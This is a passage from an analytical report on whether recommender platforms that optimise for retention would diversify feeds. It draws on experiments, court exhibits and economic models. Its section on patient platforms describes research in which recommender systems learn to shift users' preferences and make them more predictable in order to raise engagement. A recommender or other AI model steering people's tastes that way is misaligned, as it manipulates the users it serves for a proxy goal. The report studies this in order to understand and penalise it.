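Firms can avoid some of these errors by learning the formula from past experiments instead of ordinary user data, but they need at least as many long experiments as the formula has early measures, and few companies have enough. Chance differences between groups can also mislead them. A group that happens to contain keener users will have both more early viewing and higher retention, so a comparison across many experiments can show a link between the two even if none of the changes had any effect.

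#### How often the forecasts agree with longer tests

Netflix has published the largest check of such forecasts. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts based on the first 14 days of data with results after 63 days, across 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation software. The forecasts and the results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 percent of the time.

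That figure is high partly because most changes had no detectable effect at either point. If Netflix had relied on the forecasts, it would have released 65 percent of the changes that the 63-day results supported, and 79 percent of the changes it released would have had that support. So for every 100 changes worth releasing, it would have released 65, missed 35, and also released about 17 that the longer test didn't support. None of the changes it would have released proved significantly harmful.

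Zhang and colleagues argue that this trade-off is worthwhile because shorter tests let the company try more ideas. The company would need to run about 53 percent more two-week tests to get the same total benefit. But they treat all missed improvements alike, and a firm that relies on two-week tests might consistently miss those that develop slowly. The comparison also covers only nine weeks, and the 63-day average includes the 14 days used to make the forecast, so some agreement between the forecast and the average is automatic.

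The choice of early measure can matter more than the length of the test. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares ways of choosing which customers to target. Choosing them by a surrogate index for 18-month revenue did detectably better than the existing practice, but choosing them by revenue over the first one to six months did not.

### Long-running holdout groups

A firm eventually has to observe the slow outcome to check its forecast. It can do so with a holdout group, a small random set of users who don't receive a change for months or years after everyone else does. Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that have run experiments on a single feature for three months or more.

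Holdouts have shown that the effects of changing a feed can persist and change in size over time. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and research published in 2022 found that these users saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day than others. Facebook tested a partly chronological feed in 2018. Time spent had fallen by 3 percent after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Both cases show what holdouts can measure, but they concern the whole ranking system, so they don't show what a more varied feed would do.

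Most holdouts don't isolate the effect of one decision. A company may withhold a year's worth of changes from the same group, and then it can't tell which change caused a difference in retention. The company also keeps developing the product during the test, and the product's software learns from new data, so the feed in month twelve may differ a good deal from the one in month one.

Selection is the more serious problem for anyone interested in variety, because teams tend to stop experiments that look bad at the start. If a varied feed loses viewing in its first two weeks, the team probably ends the test before any benefit from retention could appear. Experiments that run for a year are therefore less likely to include changes with an early loss and a later gain. The workshop participants believed such reversals to be rare, and they may be right, but stopping tests early would make reversals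 look rare even if they were common.

### Asking people whether they will come back

Firms can also ask users directly. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Meta, tested a survey question about individual videos on a large social media service. Right after a video, the app asked people how likely they were "to return to [the platform] to view more posts like this", on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The survey appeared at random, even after videos people had skipped, and collected 63,708 responses in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025.

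The team then predicted whether each person would come back the next day, first from their behaviour alone and then with a survey answer added. It compared the new question with two others, about whether the video was worth the person's time and whether it matched their interests.

| Information used | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
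| Behaviour only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Behaviour and likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Behaviour and "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Behaviour and match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Since few people answer surveys, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to estimate how any user would answer for any video. The ranking then promoted videos with an estimated chance of a positive answer above 76 percent, demoted those below 38 percent and left the rest unchanged.

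In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent, with a margin of error of 0.026. Likes rose by 0.17 percent, and people marked videos as "not interested" 2.6 percent less often. The gain in sessions is a fifth of the one Meta reported for its best Reels update, and it may be close to zero. Still, the test shows that a large advertising company is willing to use a forecast of return visits in its ranking, and that doing so need not reduce engagement.

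Bakhshi and colleagues caution that next-day visits and a two-week test can't establish effects on long-term value. The survey question is also a poor guide to whether a feed is varied enough, because it is about "posts like this". A football fan could answer "very likely" after every football clip and still get bored with a feed of nothing else. To detect that boredom, the survey would have to cover the whole session, which the team suggests as future work.

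### Who sets the targets

Even a reliable forecast matters only if it affects decisions. Cunningham and colleagues say that firms set objectives at several levels. The company may aim for more daily users and revenue. A team's target is often measured by comparing its users with a holdout group over six to twelve months. Firms usually decide whether to launch a single feature based on one or two weeks of data.

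The varied feed in the worked case could meet a team's twelve-month target, but it would first have to pass the launch test. Quarterly reviews would not help, because the feed would still be slightly behind after two quarters. A long-term target therefore helps only if managers are willing to overrule the launch test.

Lawsuits over social media's effects on young people have made some of Meta's targets public. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) describes a 2015 email, shown at a Los Angeles trial, in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set a goal of increasing the time users spent by 12 percent in 2016. Another exhibit, from 2022, listed "milestones" for Instagram that, according to the television station KQ2, projected a rise in average use from 40 minutes a day in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026, an increase of 15 percent.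 In a separate document, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, described a personal "stretch goal" of getting on track to pass TikTok in time spent.

Zuckerberg testified that he had stopped giving teams "specific goals around time", according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. He said that people use valuable products more, and that Meta measured time partly to compare itself with competitors. The article notes that most of the documents about time spent were from 2017 or 2018. Quartz reports that he also denied trying to maximise time spent "in a given month".

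The 2022 milestones cover several years, which suggests that Meta looked beyond the current quarter. But a firm can plan years ahead and still aim for more minutes per person. The milestones also don't show that anyone's bonus depended on reaching them. Bonuses tied to the milestones would be stronger evidence of how Meta rewarded its managers.

At another trial in August 2026, the former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar told jurors that the company put profit before safety when designing its products, and that it focused on how often and for how long people used them. Ortutay (2026), in *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*, reports that Meta rejected the states' claims and said the evidence would show its commitment to safety. If Béjar is right about what Meta measured, the company was tracking return visits as well as viewing time. He describes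 both as in conflict with users' wellbeing.

### Proposals that Facebook and YouTube rejected or weakened

Outsiders learn about individual decisions mainly from leaks, court exhibits and company announcements. Employees tend to leak what alarms them, lawyers choose exhibits that help their side, and companies publicise sacrifices that reflect well on them. A well-documented case can therefore show that a firm turned down a change, and sometimes why, but not how often this happens at companies that run tens of thousands of experiments a year and publish very few.

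The case closest to a filter bubble comes from Facebook. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) draws on internal documents and interviews to describe Common Ground, a task force that worked on polarisation in 2017 and 2018. One of its ideas was to recommend a wider range of Facebook groups than people would ordinarily come across. In mid-2018 the team warned that its proposals might reduce engagement. It described some of them as "antigrowth" and said they would require the company to "take a moral stance". The team later disbanded. Its warning was a prediction, and the article reports no measured loss of engagement from recommending more varied groups.

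Besides the concerns about engagement, Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, considered efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic", according to people familiar with the discussions. He and others also worried that some changes would hurt conservative users and publishers more than others, at a time when the company faced accusations of political bias.

Political caution and commercial interest are also hard to separate in Facebook's response to Sparing Sharing, a proposal to limit the spread of posts favoured by hyperactive users. Facebook's ranking gave someone who reacted to 1,500 posts more influence than someone who reacted to 15, and the most active accounts were far more partisan than average. In the model by Germano and colleagues, that pattern makes ranking by likes and shares polarising. Executives objected that the proposal would penalise publishers with enthusiastic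 followers, and Zuckerberg approved it at a fifth of the proposed strength.

Kaplan told the newspaper he had wanted to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the review of such changes, and that he and other executives had approved some of them. Guy Rosen, who ran Facebook's work on harmful content, replied in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020) that the article had used a couple of "isolated initiatives" and ignored dozens of other changes. He said the company had reduced divisive content "sometimes at the expense of revenues", but gave no amounts. The newspaper's podcast about the story had wrongly suggested that executives took no steps against polarisation, and the newspaper later corrected it.

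#### Posts that users called bad for the world

A 2020 Facebook experiment shows more precisely how a measured loss changed a decision. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the company asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. A team trained software to predict which posts users would call bad, and moved those posts down the feed.

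People saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried a weaker version, which covered more posts but demoted each one less. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

A spokesman, Joe Osborne, said that Facebook never changes its feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. The summary does show that a fall in sessions was enough to make the team try again. But sessions are closer to retention than clicks are, since they count how often people return. A firm that cared about retention and trusted an early measure of it would have made the same decision. When Facebook weakened its quality rules for a group of users, activity rose at first but was lower after two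 years, so the early fall in sessions in this experiment might also have reversed.

Zuckerberg took a similar position that year on a proposal to remove a boost for posts that the software expected long chains of people to reshare. Facebook had already done this for civic and health information. According to an internal memo described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), he was open to testing the change more widely, but the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with its main measure of interaction. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the downsides of relying on engagement for such topics had come to outweigh the benefits.

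#### Guillaume Chaslot's account of YouTube

Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who worked on YouTube's recommender, was worried about filter bubbles. He says that he and some colleagues used their own time to design changes that would diversify what people saw, but that his managers adopted none of them. "Watch time was the priority," he recalled in an interview excerpted by VideoNuze, which covers online video.

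Google fired Chaslot in 2013. *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018), an opinion article in The New York Times, reports that the company cited his job performance, while he maintains that it fired him for pushing for change. His account is first-hand but comes from one side of a dispute, and it doesn't include test results showing how much his changes would have reduced viewing. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judges partly from surveys, shares and likes.

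YouTube also went on to diversify its home page by 2018, after finding that this increased viewing. The short-term argument predicts that a platform will adopt variety that raises engagement. This is consistent with Chaslot's complaint, which concerned variety that might have lowered it.

### Losses that companies accepted

YouTube had given up some engagement shortly before Chaslot left. In 2012 it stopped ranking videos to maximise clicks alone and began to combine clicks with watch time. Cunningham and colleagues report that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long term. The new measure was better but still short-term, and by Chaslot's account YouTube then prioritised it over other aims.

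Facebook made a larger and more public sacrifice when it overhauled its feed in January 2018. Zuckerberg announced that posts from friends and family would take priority over professionally made content. He expected "the time people spend on Facebook and some measures of engagement" to fall, but thought the change would be good for the business in the long term.

The internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed support both parts of that forecast. Tests in August 2018 showed that people were spending less time on Facebook, but the number using it each day had mostly improved and a long fall in comments had slowed. The documents also show a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. An employee in a training video warned that people would "probably leave the app if it's bad for them".

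This is a clear case of a company accepting less viewing to keep its users, which is the trade-off the retention argument depends on. The change did not produce the variety critics want. The new formula gave one point for a like, five for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment. Publishers and political parties responded with angrier posts, and company researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage. In surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Backstrom replied that any such system can be exploited and that a team was working to limit this.

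In 2019 YouTube decided to stop recommending conspiracy videos. Tubefilter's *Former Algorithm Engineer Guillaume Chaslot Calls YouTube’s Decision To Stop Recommending Conspiracy* (2019) reports that Chaslot called the decision "a historic victory". If those videos held people's attention as well as he believed, the company lost some viewing, but without a figure for the loss we can't tell how much viewing it would be willing to give up. YouTube also had safety and reputational reasons to act, which it would not have if a feed were merely repetitive. Two years later, the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on internet policy, complained that people were still reporting problems with conspiracy content.

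Facebook made a comparable choice about politics after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. According to a newspaper report excerpted by Election Law Blog, the company reduced political content by more than almost anyone outside it knew, but stopped short of the most aggressive option, ending all recommendations of political content. The change may have made room for other subjects in feeds that were mostly partisan posts, while it removed a topic from feeds that contained only a little politics. It did not show either group of users more of the other side's arguments.

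## What retention leaves out

Suppose a platform could predict exactly how each change to its feed would affect retention, and always chose the feed that kept the most users. It would stop showing people so many similar videos that they got bored and left, because losing users costs it money. But critics also worry about people who are content with a narrow feed, people who stay mainly because their friends do, and effects on public debate that reach people who never use the service. The platform would still have little reason to act on these concerns.

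### Returning is not the same as benefiting

The retention argument treats a return visit as a sign that a service is worth someone's time. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question the broader assumption that people's behaviour shows what they want. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

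In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. The impulsive side reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if it likes an item, the user goes straight on to the next one. The forward-looking side compares the visit with other uses of the time and decides whether to open the service at all. Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. Four numbers determine what happens:

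- v is the value of each item to the forward-looking side while it is still interested.
- q is the chance that its interest survives each item.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, which the researchers call "moreishness".
- W is what the user could gain by spending the same time on something else.

On average,

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

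In each formula, the part with q covers the items people watch while they are interested. The part with p covers the items they watch on impulse afterwards. They get nothing from these items and lose W on each. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so interest lasts ten items on average.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
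| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | The user stops visiting | 0 |

As content becomes more moreish, people watch more and benefit less. Viewing peaks when a visit is worth nothing to them, and just beyond that point they quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a platform can change only p, the moreishness of its content. If more moreish content is also more valuable, viewing and benefit rise together at first, but viewing still peaks where the benefit has fallen to zero. The platform in the model wants to help its users, but it can see only what they do.

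In the model, variety could also help users while reducing engagement. When a platform mixes several kinds of content, the mixture's p, q and v are the averages of the values for each kind. If a feed with a moreishness of 0.8 replaced half its items with equally valuable ones with a moreishness of 0.2, the average would be 0.5. Users would watch 11 items instead of 14, and their net benefit would rise from 1 to 4. But when a service lets people choose from a menu of recommendations, variety can have the opposite effect, because a longer menu is more likely to include something that appeals to their impulsive side.

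#### What return visits can reveal

A defender of retention can reply that these problems come from measuring how long people stay, and that a firm should instead measure whether they come back. Kleinberg and colleagues accept much of this. In their model, a user's forward-looking side decides whether to visit, so a firm can learn something about how much users benefit from the number of visitors that it can't learn from session length.

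Suppose people have different alternatives, with W spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. With no moreishness, everyone visits and watches ten items. When p is 0.8, visitors watch 14 items each, but only 57 percent of people still visit, so total viewing falls by a fifth. A platform that also counted the people who had stopped coming would choose the less moreish feed.

A study on a real service offers some support for this. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied what they call tolerance, when people keep watching something after realising they don't want it. Most recommenders would record that as interest. On a video platform with millions of users, the team trained the recommender to treat tolerated videos differently from welcome ones, and the share of users who returned the next day rose by up to 0.67 percent. Reducing wasted time therefore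 improved retention, at least over one day.

The argument from retention is weaker if people open an app without really deciding to. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that people may return out of habit or compulsion, or because they lack alternatives. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit out of their model, in which using the service today doesn't make anyone want it more tomorrow.

#### An experiment on digital addiction

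In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured habit directly. They define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something today increases the desire to use it tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

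To test for habit, the researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group. In the following three weeks the difference was 12 minutes a day, about a fifth of the original reduction.

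To test for self-control problems, the experiment gave another random selection of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people couldn't immediately override it. Use of the tool was optional, but 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. People were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which would make little sense if they were already using the apps only as much as they wished.

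Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, caused 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief about the experiment, reports that the figure was under ten minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 percent. More than 70 percent said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, which does not suggest a careful decision about whether to visit.

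Habit also gives a platform a reason to increase use even if its users don't benefit. If the effect is equally strong for increases and decreases in use, extra viewing this month leads to some extra viewing next month, whether or not people are glad of it. A firm with perfect retention data would count the extra viewing as a success in either case.

Overuse doesn't mean that people would be better off without these services. The brief puts the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year for American social media users, while estimates of the value people get from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, its volunteers weren't representative of Americans, and the researchers guided them through setting limits. It measured time spent, not whether anyone left. It also didn't examine how varied people's feeds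 were, and a varied feed could be just as hard to put down as a narrow one.

### Staying because others stay

Even someone with perfect self-control may stay on a service they wish did not exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested this with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) is a shorter brief on the experiment, which had more than 1,000 participants.

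The researchers asked students how much money they would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. They then asked how much students would need if other participants at their university were also being asked to deactivate. Finally, students said how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at their university, including themselves, to deactivate. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that they might later receive a randomly chosen offer to deactivate, but only if their earlier answers suggested they would accept it.

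| Average value for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs when others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

The average TikTok user would demand $55 to quit while others stayed, but would pay $24 for everyone to quit. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76 percent of those on Instagram and 40 percent of those on TikTok named as their main motive. People without accounts wanted the platforms gone even more, and 83 percent of those who did not use TikTok would pay something for a campus-wide deactivation.

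This weakens the link between a better feed and retention. Suppose a more varied feed would be worth an extra $10 every four weeks to the average TikTok user. Leaving while others stay would then cost that user $65 instead of $55, but the user stays in both cases, so the improvement doesn't show up in retention. Only people close to leaving would change their decision, and that group may be fairly small at any time, since about 90 percent of users put a positive value on access while others stayed.

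A firm can also raise retention by making non-users worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides video comments from people without accounts, and that X blocks them from seeing full threads. These restrictions can keep users from leaving even if no one's feed improves.

Having friends on a service is also a real benefit. Users valued TikTok $16 less when others might leave too, and some of that difference comes from the pleasure of sharing it with people they know. People who feel unable to leave can still use a service less, as many Pandora listeners did, so a platform funded by advertising has some reason to please them.

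The study covers only students, whose social lives may depend on these apps more than other people's do. Some of its authors also founded a company that organises collective breaks from social media. The answers about TikTok are not fully consistent either. In the experiment, 60 percent of its users put a negative value on its presence at their university, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. Students might also want TikTok gone because it takes up their evenings, regardless of how varied its videos are.

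### Many hobbies and one political side

A platform can keep people interested with a wide range of subjects and still show them only one side of politics. Suppose someone's feed has 100 items: ten on each of nine hobbies, and ten political items from the party they support. They click on hobby items with probability 0.25, on items from their own party with probability 0.20, and on items from the other party with probability 0.12. The platform could keep this feed, replace half of the political items with the other party's, or drop politics and divide the space among the hobbies.

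| Feed | Expected clicks | Topic entropy (bits) | Party entropy of political items (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and one party | 24.5 | 3.32 | 0 |
| Hobbies and both parties | 24.1 | 3.32 | 1 |
| Hobbies only | 25.0 | 3.17 | No political items |

Adding the other party to the feed reduces clicks by 1.6 percent and leaves topic entropy unchanged. By the break-even rule without discounting, this is profitable only if it prevents about one departure in sixty. But someone with ten subjects to choose from is probably not leaving out of boredom. If they are, adding another hobby would solve the problem with a smaller loss of clicks, and the most profitable feed in the table contains no politics.

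The result depends on what the recommender counts as variety. If both parties' items count as one topic, as they do here and could in Google's topic clusters, a recommender rewarded for variety gets no more reward for showing an item the user disagrees with than for showing one the user agrees with.

*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a simulation of 1,000 users whose chance of staying with the system depends directly on the entropy, or variety, of the recommended list. In one version users always prefer more entropy, and in another they prefer a moderate amount. A recommender can succeed by finding the amount they like. If the categories are hobbies, that goal doesn't reward adding an opposing argument.

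Some people want political variety, though, and a platform focused on retention would have a reason to give it to them. In one of the experiments by Liu and colleagues, moderates who began with a conservative video left sooner when the recommendations were slanted. Politics is also a small part of most feeds, so the loss from balancing it need not be large. In the example, all of it comes from five items in a hundred.

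These points apply least to committed partisans, who may be the people who most worry critics. If they prefer agreeable political items and don't get bored with their feeds, the platform has no reason to accept even a very small loss. Viewpoint diversity would increase retention among them only if one-sidedness itself made them leave, and none of the retention experiments on music, video or pictures tested that.

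### Costs that fall on public debate

Many critics worry about narrow feeds because of their effects on people other than the user. A voter who never sees the other side's case may vote on poor information or treat opponents with contempt, and the results affect everyone in the country. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction between the platform and its user.

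Suppose a country has ten million people, all of whom use the same service. Giving one person a politically mixed feed costs the platform $1 a year in advertising revenue, but the improvement in public debate is worth $3 a year in total, spread evenly over the population. If everyone got a mixed feed, the platform would lose $1 a year per person and each person would be $3 a year better off, so the country as a whole would gain.

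A platform that maximised retention would still keep the narrow feeds. People decide whether to stay by comparing life on the service with life off it, and the state of public debate is the same either way. Someone who quits in disgust at polarisation still lives among polarised neighbours, and someone who gains $3 from a healthier debate keeps that gain after deleting the app. Because this benefit doesn't affect whether anyone stays, even perfect retention data would leave it out.

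Bursztyn and colleagues measured a different externality, the fear of missing out among people without accounts, which has nothing to do with politics. Their study shows that a popular service can harm people who don't use it, but it can't be used to estimate how much narrow feeds harm public debate.

That harm may be small. In the experiments on Facebook, changing people's feeds for a few months had little or no measurable effect on their political attitudes. But those experiments changed only some people's feeds, so they could miss harm that develops across a whole society. When Facebook changed its ranking for everyone in 2018, publishers and political parties responded with angrier posts, which an experiment on a few thousand users would be unlikely to provoke.

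The $3 in the example could also be negative. Levy found that news from the other side reduced hostility towards the opposing party, but in the model by Mostagir and Siderius, mixing communities sometimes spread extreme views. If a more varied feed did the same, a firm that ignored public debate would avoid that harm by accident. By the externality argument, platforms have no reason to count either effect. Courts and regulators can make a firm pay for some of the harm, but the firm would then be responding to them, not to its retention figures.

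### When a patient platform changes what people want

So far, we have assumed that users' tastes stay fixed while the platform tries to satisfy them. Over a long enough period, a platform can also gain by changing those tastes, and such a change is worth more to a platform that gives more weight to the future.

Suppose a recommender fills one slot in each session with either a cookery video or a partisan political video. The user clicks on cookery videos with a fixed probability of 0.25. The probability for political videos starts at 0.20 but rises by 0.01 each time the user sees one.

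| Sessions counted | Clicks if always cookery | Clicks if always political |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.45 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 5.90 |

A recommender that counts clicks over only one session, or even ten, gets more of them by showing cooking videos, but over twenty sessions it gets more by turning the user into a political enthusiast. This can happen without any political aim, as long as the recommender learns from past data that people who watch many political videos click more later.

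#### Simulations of the problem

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how this could happen even if nobody intended to build a recommender that optimizes for long-term results. A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. If it learns only from the next click, it can't benefit from changing users, so the incentive to change them remains "hidden".

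The researchers' simulated news service had several types of user. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much they liked the top article. The researchers trained some recommenders in the ordinary way and others in groups of 20, where they regularly replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate. This selection worked over longer periods than a single click, so it could favour recommenders whose earlier choices had made users more predictable.

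The groups of recommenders became accurate faster, but they also changed users' interests faster and by a larger amount. The mix of users also changed faster, typically leaving only one type after a few hundred steps. The simulation shows that a change in the training method can increase the effect while the stated goal stays the same. It doesn't show that real users behave this way, because Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of such changes into it. They also tried rotating recommenders among separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from the users it had changed. This worked in simpler tests but not in the news simulation.

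A firm's retention rate can rise because a whole type of user has left. Suppose half of a service's users are moderates, 10 percent of whom leave each month, and the other half are partisans, 2 percent of whom leave. Average monthly retention is 94 percent. Once the moderates have gone, it rises to 98 percent, although the service is less than half its former size. A firm that looked only at the percentage would see an improvement and miss the lost revenue.

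Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, study recommenders that developers deliberately train for long-term engagement. They say some tastes are more profitable than others because a service may have more content to satisfy them, and because people with a strong preference for one kind of content may engage more than people with mild preferences.

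In one simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point. A recommender that considered only immediate engagement had the same effect, but a weaker one. When users saw random items, their preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

Carroll and colleagues proposed that, before releasing a new recommender, firms use past data to predict how it would change people's preferences. A firm could then penalise the recommender for moving preferences far from where a trusted alternative, such as random recommendations, would have led them. In the simulation, recommenders trained with this penalty avoided the manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. Because the penalty is deliberately set conservatively, it would also discourage some harmless changes, such as a growing love of opera.

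A patient recommender could gain by broadening people's tastes if having broad interests makes them stay longer. In the cookery example, the result would be the same if the second topic were foreign news and the user's interest in it grew with exposure. Whether the recommender broadens or narrows tastes depends on which tastes are easiest to develop and most profitable to satisfy. A firm that looks only at retention has no reason to care whether users would approve of the change.

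#### Evidence from real users

Carroll and colleagues noted in their paper that nobody had yet measured how far recommenders manipulate people's preferences in practice. Some of the later experiments described above are relevant to this question. People on X kept following the accounts that the algorithmic feed had led them to, while the slanted recommendations that Liu and colleagues tested hardly affected opinions. The celebrity videos on the Chinese platform also had a lasting effect, but they may only have revealed an interest people already had.

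Recommendations can therefore have lasting effects on what people choose to see, but the evidence that they change political opinions is weaker. None of these experiments compared a recommender trained for long-term engagement with one trained for immediate clicks, so they don't show whether the first shifts tastes more. A platform could test this by randomly assigning users to the two systems for several months, then giving both groups the same mixed feed and comparing what they choose.

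## How business models, competition and law change the calculation

A platform's business model determines how much revenue it loses when people watch less, which is the loss d in the break-even rule. Rivals affect how many more users stay if the feed improves, and the law can add a cost that the rule leaves out.

### Advertising and subscriptions

Less viewing lowers an advertising service's income but does not directly lower a subscription service's. Suppose a user brings in $10 a month and 5 percent of users leave each month. Without discounting, the lifetime value of a user is $200. Now suppose a more varied feed cuts viewing by 10 percent and lowers monthly departures to 4.5 percent. The lifetime value rises to about $222 for the subscription service but stays at $200 for the advertising service, assuming advertising income falls in proportion to viewing.

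| Source of income | Narrow feed | Varied feed |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising only | $200 | $200 |
| Half advertising, half fees | $200 | $211 |
| Fees only | $200 | $222 |

The advertising service gains nothing from the change, while the subscription service earns 11 percent more from each user.

Yet subscription services also work hard to increase viewing, because people who hardly use a service are more likely to notice that they are still paying for it. If the lost viewing in the example raised departures to 5.2 percent, the varied feed would be worth only $192 to the subscription service. Viewing is also a convenient early proxy for cancellations. And many subscribers now see ads. At streaming services that offer plans with and without ads, 46 percent of subscriptions in 2025 were for plans with ads, according to figures cited in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*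 (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025).

Fees also don't guarantee variety. The listeners whose individual diversity fell in Spotify's podcast experiment were all paying subscribers.

#### Why platforms choose advertising

Acemoglu and colleagues model a platform that can charge users a fee, show them ads or do both. The ads contain some information about whether a product suits the viewer. "Sophisticated" users know how often an ad makes an unsuitable product look good, while "naive" users underestimate how often this happens.

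Suppose a product suits half of all users. An ad makes it look good to 80 percent of the people it suits and 40 percent of those it doesn't. Sophisticated users put the chance that the product suits them at 67 percent after a good impression and 25 percent after a bad one. Their average estimate is still 50 percent, so the ad helps them choose but doesn't increase their total purchases. Naive users think that the ad makes an unsuitable product look good only 10 percent of the time, so their estimates are 89 and 18 percent, and their average rises to 61 percent. They buy more, and the platform can charge the advertiser for those extra sales.

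If the platform must choose between fees and ads, it usually chooses ads, and shows so many that sophisticated users stay away. The advertiser also raises its price because of the extra demand, so sophisticated users pay more for the product even though they never joined the platform. If the platform can offer both, it typically sells a subscription to sophisticated users and shows naive ones many ads. Both groups are worse off than under a pure subscription model.

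Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about advertising. They used their Facebook experiment to simulate other ways of funding the service, and found that advertising was about as profitable as a subscription and left users better off. This is mainly because charging users drives away far more of them than showing ads does. When the simulated service let users choose, only about 17 percent paid to avoid ads.

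The two studies reach different conclusions about users' welfare partly because they make different assumptions about ads. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, ads lead some people to buy things they wouldn't buy if they understood the ads better. The Facebook simulation compares ways of paying for the service and doesn't count such losses. Neither study examines variety. Acemoglu and colleagues hold the time each user spends on the platform fixed, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hold the quality of the content fixed. But both studies suggest that large social media services will keep relying on ads unless something outside the firm changes, so they will keep losing revenue when people view less.

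Advertising doesn't always favour familiar content, though. In Chen and colleagues' model, an ad-funded platform also shows viewers some popular creators from outside their interests.

### Competition for users and for minutes

Rivals affect a platform's calculation in two opposing ways. They give bored users somewhere else to go, which makes it more valuable to keep people satisfied. They also make it riskier to show an unappealing item, because the user can switch to another app.

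The table uses the break-even rule without discounting. Under this rule, variety pays if it reduces departures by a larger percentage than it reduces revenue. The figures are invented.

| Situation | Revenue lost through variety | Departures prevented | Better feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | 3% | 2% | Narrow |
| Bored users can move to a rival for good | 3% | 10% | Varied |
| Users also switch apps during a session | 12% | 10% | Narrow |

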